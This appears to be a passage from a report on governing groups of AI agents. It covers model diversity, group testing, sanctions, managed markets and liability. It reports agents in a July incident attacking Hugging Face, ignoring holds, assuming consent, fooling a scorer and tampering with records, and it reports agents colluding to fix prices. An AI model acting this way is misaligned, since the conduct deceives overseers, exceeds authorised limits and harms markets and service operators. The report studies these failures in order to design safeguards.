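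If an agent has to wait an hour for an answer, its team may work around it, and the agent may assume consent, as one July agent did after about 40 seconds.

### More variety among models

Copies of one model can fail together, so a company could build its teams from several models. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026), who worked on the naming-game experiments, warns that a market with millions of participants can behave like one with a handful if they all think alike. The paper's example is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when a large automated selling program interacted with high-speed traders, and American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

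The measured benefit of mixing models is modest. At the correlations in the *SynthAVE* study, choosing every agent from a different model family would raise the limit on effective votes only from 1.9 to 2.9. In Kohli's data, the gain would be even smaller. But both studies measured judgements, and mixing models might help more with conflicts over a shared resource, where agents only need to avoid doing the same thing at the same moment. Nobody has repeated Anthropic's test of an overloaded job queue with a mixture of models.

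Mixing models can also make a team less safe, as Xu and colleagues found when they put cheap worker models under a stronger orchestrator. A varied team is more likely to include a model that is weak or behaves unethically, and the other models may copy it.

Mixing models could also hinder communication, if the July agents understood one another's terse messages because they shared a model. A mixed population might have found it harder to organise an attack, but an authorised team of mixed models would also find it harder to work together. An easier option is to keep one model and vary how its copies check a result, which caught the false lemma in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

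### Testing groups before release

Developers could also test groups of agents before releasing a model, instead of inferring group behaviour from tests of single agents. Group tests can look for failures that appear only when agents interact. Such failures have occurred in experiments and in the July incident, but companies rarely test for them.

It is less clear that a group test would catch the failure in time. A useful test for the July behaviour would have needed many agents with a shared channel, impossible tasks and several days to run. OpenAI ran almost exactly this test by accident in May and June, and still missed the significance of what its agents were doing. A test helps only if somebody examines the interactions and has the power to delay a release.

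Testing takes much more computation when the misbehaviour is rare. To be 95% confident that a group misbehaves in fewer than 1% of runs, a company would need about 300 independent runs without an incident. If each used 2 billion output tokens, as Martin's team did, the total would be 600 billion, or twice what OpenAI used on all its mathematical problems. Testing smaller groups would take fewer tokens, but the results may not apply to larger ones, because the naming game showed that a group's choices can change with its size.

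In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, partly because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Results from tests on groups of agents could become part of such a case. A developer that had tested only single agents would then have to explain why those results should hold for a thousand agents working together.

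### Rules and institutions for agents

People rely on more than good character when they deal with strangers. Anthropic notes that markets, courts and peer review change what people gain by being honest or careful, without making anyone a better judge of the truth.

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay by Bariach and Harry Law (2026), illustrates the problem with a fleet of 100 fishing boats. When a radio message warns of whales, ninety boats turn back, while ten carry on and return with a full catch. The next time, more captains will be tempted to ignore the warning. By analogy, well-behaved agents could lose business to agents that break rules, unless something makes breaking rules unprofitable, though the story is not evidence of how agents behave.

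*Institutional AI* proposes a "governance graph", a formal description of who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalised, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. For example, if two sellers' agents kept posting identical prices far above cost, the graph could specify which program may investigate, what records it must keep and what fine follows. The aim is to make obeying the rules each agent's best option, even if training has failed to make it follow them.

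A companion paper applies the framework to a simulated Cournot market, in which sellers choose how much to produce and the total supply determines the price. This setting suits sanctions because researchers can calculate the competitive price, every transaction leaves a record, and a fine reduces the profit each agent is trying to earn. In a team that writes software or plans a project, harm is harder to define and an agent may have nothing a fine could take away.

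Some of the best evidence for institutions comes from simpler rules that software enforces. The July agents could ignore a hold, but the agents that Paliskara and colleagues tested could not place an order before reading their messages. Xu and colleagues' automatic check worked similarly. Both rules improved the results. They made mistakes harder to make and did not depend on the threat of punishment.

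Sanctions also give agents a reason to hide what they do. The July agents tried to fool the scorer they expected to punish them, and they also tampered with records. A system of fines would therefore need records that agents cannot change. Even then, it could reward the agents that are best at appearing innocent.

A bad reputation is easier to shed for an agent than for a person, because a developer can copy or repurpose the agent at will. On Moltbook, each owner controlled an average of about 88 registered agents. To be useful, a reputation would have to be tied to the owner, which requires identity checks and some loss of privacy.

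### Managed markets

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose applying similar ideas to whole economies of agents. Agents would trade in managed markets under designed rules, with limits on how much their trading could affect the ordinary economy. Baronchelli reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect agent markets to emerge even if nobody plans them.

Baronchelli's examples show why rules for individual deals may not be enough. In one study, agents built on language models learned to keep prices high, although none of the owners who had authorised them to trade had authorised the resulting prices. Small changes to harmless-looking wording in the agents' instructions affected how far prices rose.

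Agents can also differ in skill without their owners noticing. In Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees in December 2025. In some runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The stronger agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while the weaker one sold the same bicycle for $38. Yet people with the weaker agent rated their deals as almost equally fair. Complaints alone would not reveal this disadvantage, so a market manager would have to compare outcomes across many users.

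Managing a market this way gives its operator a great deal of power. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them, and recommends dividing powers among several institutions. A market fully separated from the ordinary economy is also safe but of little use, and each connection that makes it useful also gives failures a route to spread.

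### Law and liability

In *Q&A*, an interview with the philosopher Christian List, Franklin and Rachman (2026) point out that laws usually deal with individuals or organisations, and that it is unclear how they should treat a swarm. List helped develop the theory that a collective such as a company can be an agent with goals of its own. But unlike a company, the July group had no registered name, assets or directors, and its leaders changed within days.

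For now, the most practical approach is to hold a company responsible for its agents. Fortune (2026) reports that liability for agents like those that attacked Hugging Face would probably fall on the company that created them. This works best when all the agents have one owner. It is harder to say who caused a harmful price or convention when agents from many companies produced it together.

Existing rules for advanced AI focus largely on models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published before the incident, covers models under the European Union's AI Act and depends on legal thresholds for computing power. A threshold for training a model stays the same however many copies later run together. Some official work, such as Reid and colleagues' study for the Australian government, treats groups of agents separately.

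OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October after the incident, urges governments to pass laws requiring developers, hosting services, businesses that deploy AI, and users to secure the systems they control. Better security would have made the July attack harder, but it would do less to prevent collusion or conflicting orders, which can occur without a break-in.

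### Is a group of well-aligned agents safe?

These proposals reflect a disagreement over whether a group of agents will be safe if developers align each agent well enough. Some people expect that it will, while others argue that groups need rules of their own.

Good evidence supports the first view. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. In the office tasks, the good behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol workers largely made up for restrictions that the hierarchy had lost. Nearly all conflicts involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 ended in a truce, unlike those involving older models. A few of the July agents refused to join the attack, which one called "clearly unethical". The board would have been far less dangerous if most agents had refused.

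The 100-fold reduction is less direct evidence for this view than it first appears, because OpenAI changed the agent's instructions and software, not its training. The result therefore also shows how strongly an agent's surroundings affect it, and *Institutional AI* makes a similar claim. Such an improvement can also offer less protection in a large group. If 1% of 10,000 agents would try to break into a system, a 100-fold reduction would lower the average number from 100 to one. If the agents act independently, there would still be a 63% chance of at least one attempt. A shared channel would let that agent pass its method to the rest, though whether they used it would again depend on how well each was aligned.

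*Institutional AI* gives three reasons to doubt that training is enough: models may acquire goals their developers did not intend, may treat safety rules as optional when those rules get in the way, and may drift into collusion when they interact. Only the third is specific to groups. One could reply to it that a well-aligned agent would refuse to fix prices, and Claude's cartels in the vending simulation did disappear after a change in training.

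The case for group rules is stronger when no agent does anything it could recognise as wrong, for example when many agents overload a job queue or two agents unknowingly leak a file together. A limit on requests or a barrier between agents could prevent such harm, whereas better values would not give the agents the information they lack.

Few people hold either view without qualification. Bariach and Law agree that safer agents make a safer population, and *Institutional AI* presents its rules as an addition to training. But both reject the first view's premise that training could eventually be enough. One way to find out would be to repeat OpenAI's infrastructure test with hundreds of agents that share a channel, once with only the individual safeguards and once with enforced group rules as well. If the 100-fold reduction held with only the individual safeguards, group rules could prevent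 little more in that setting.
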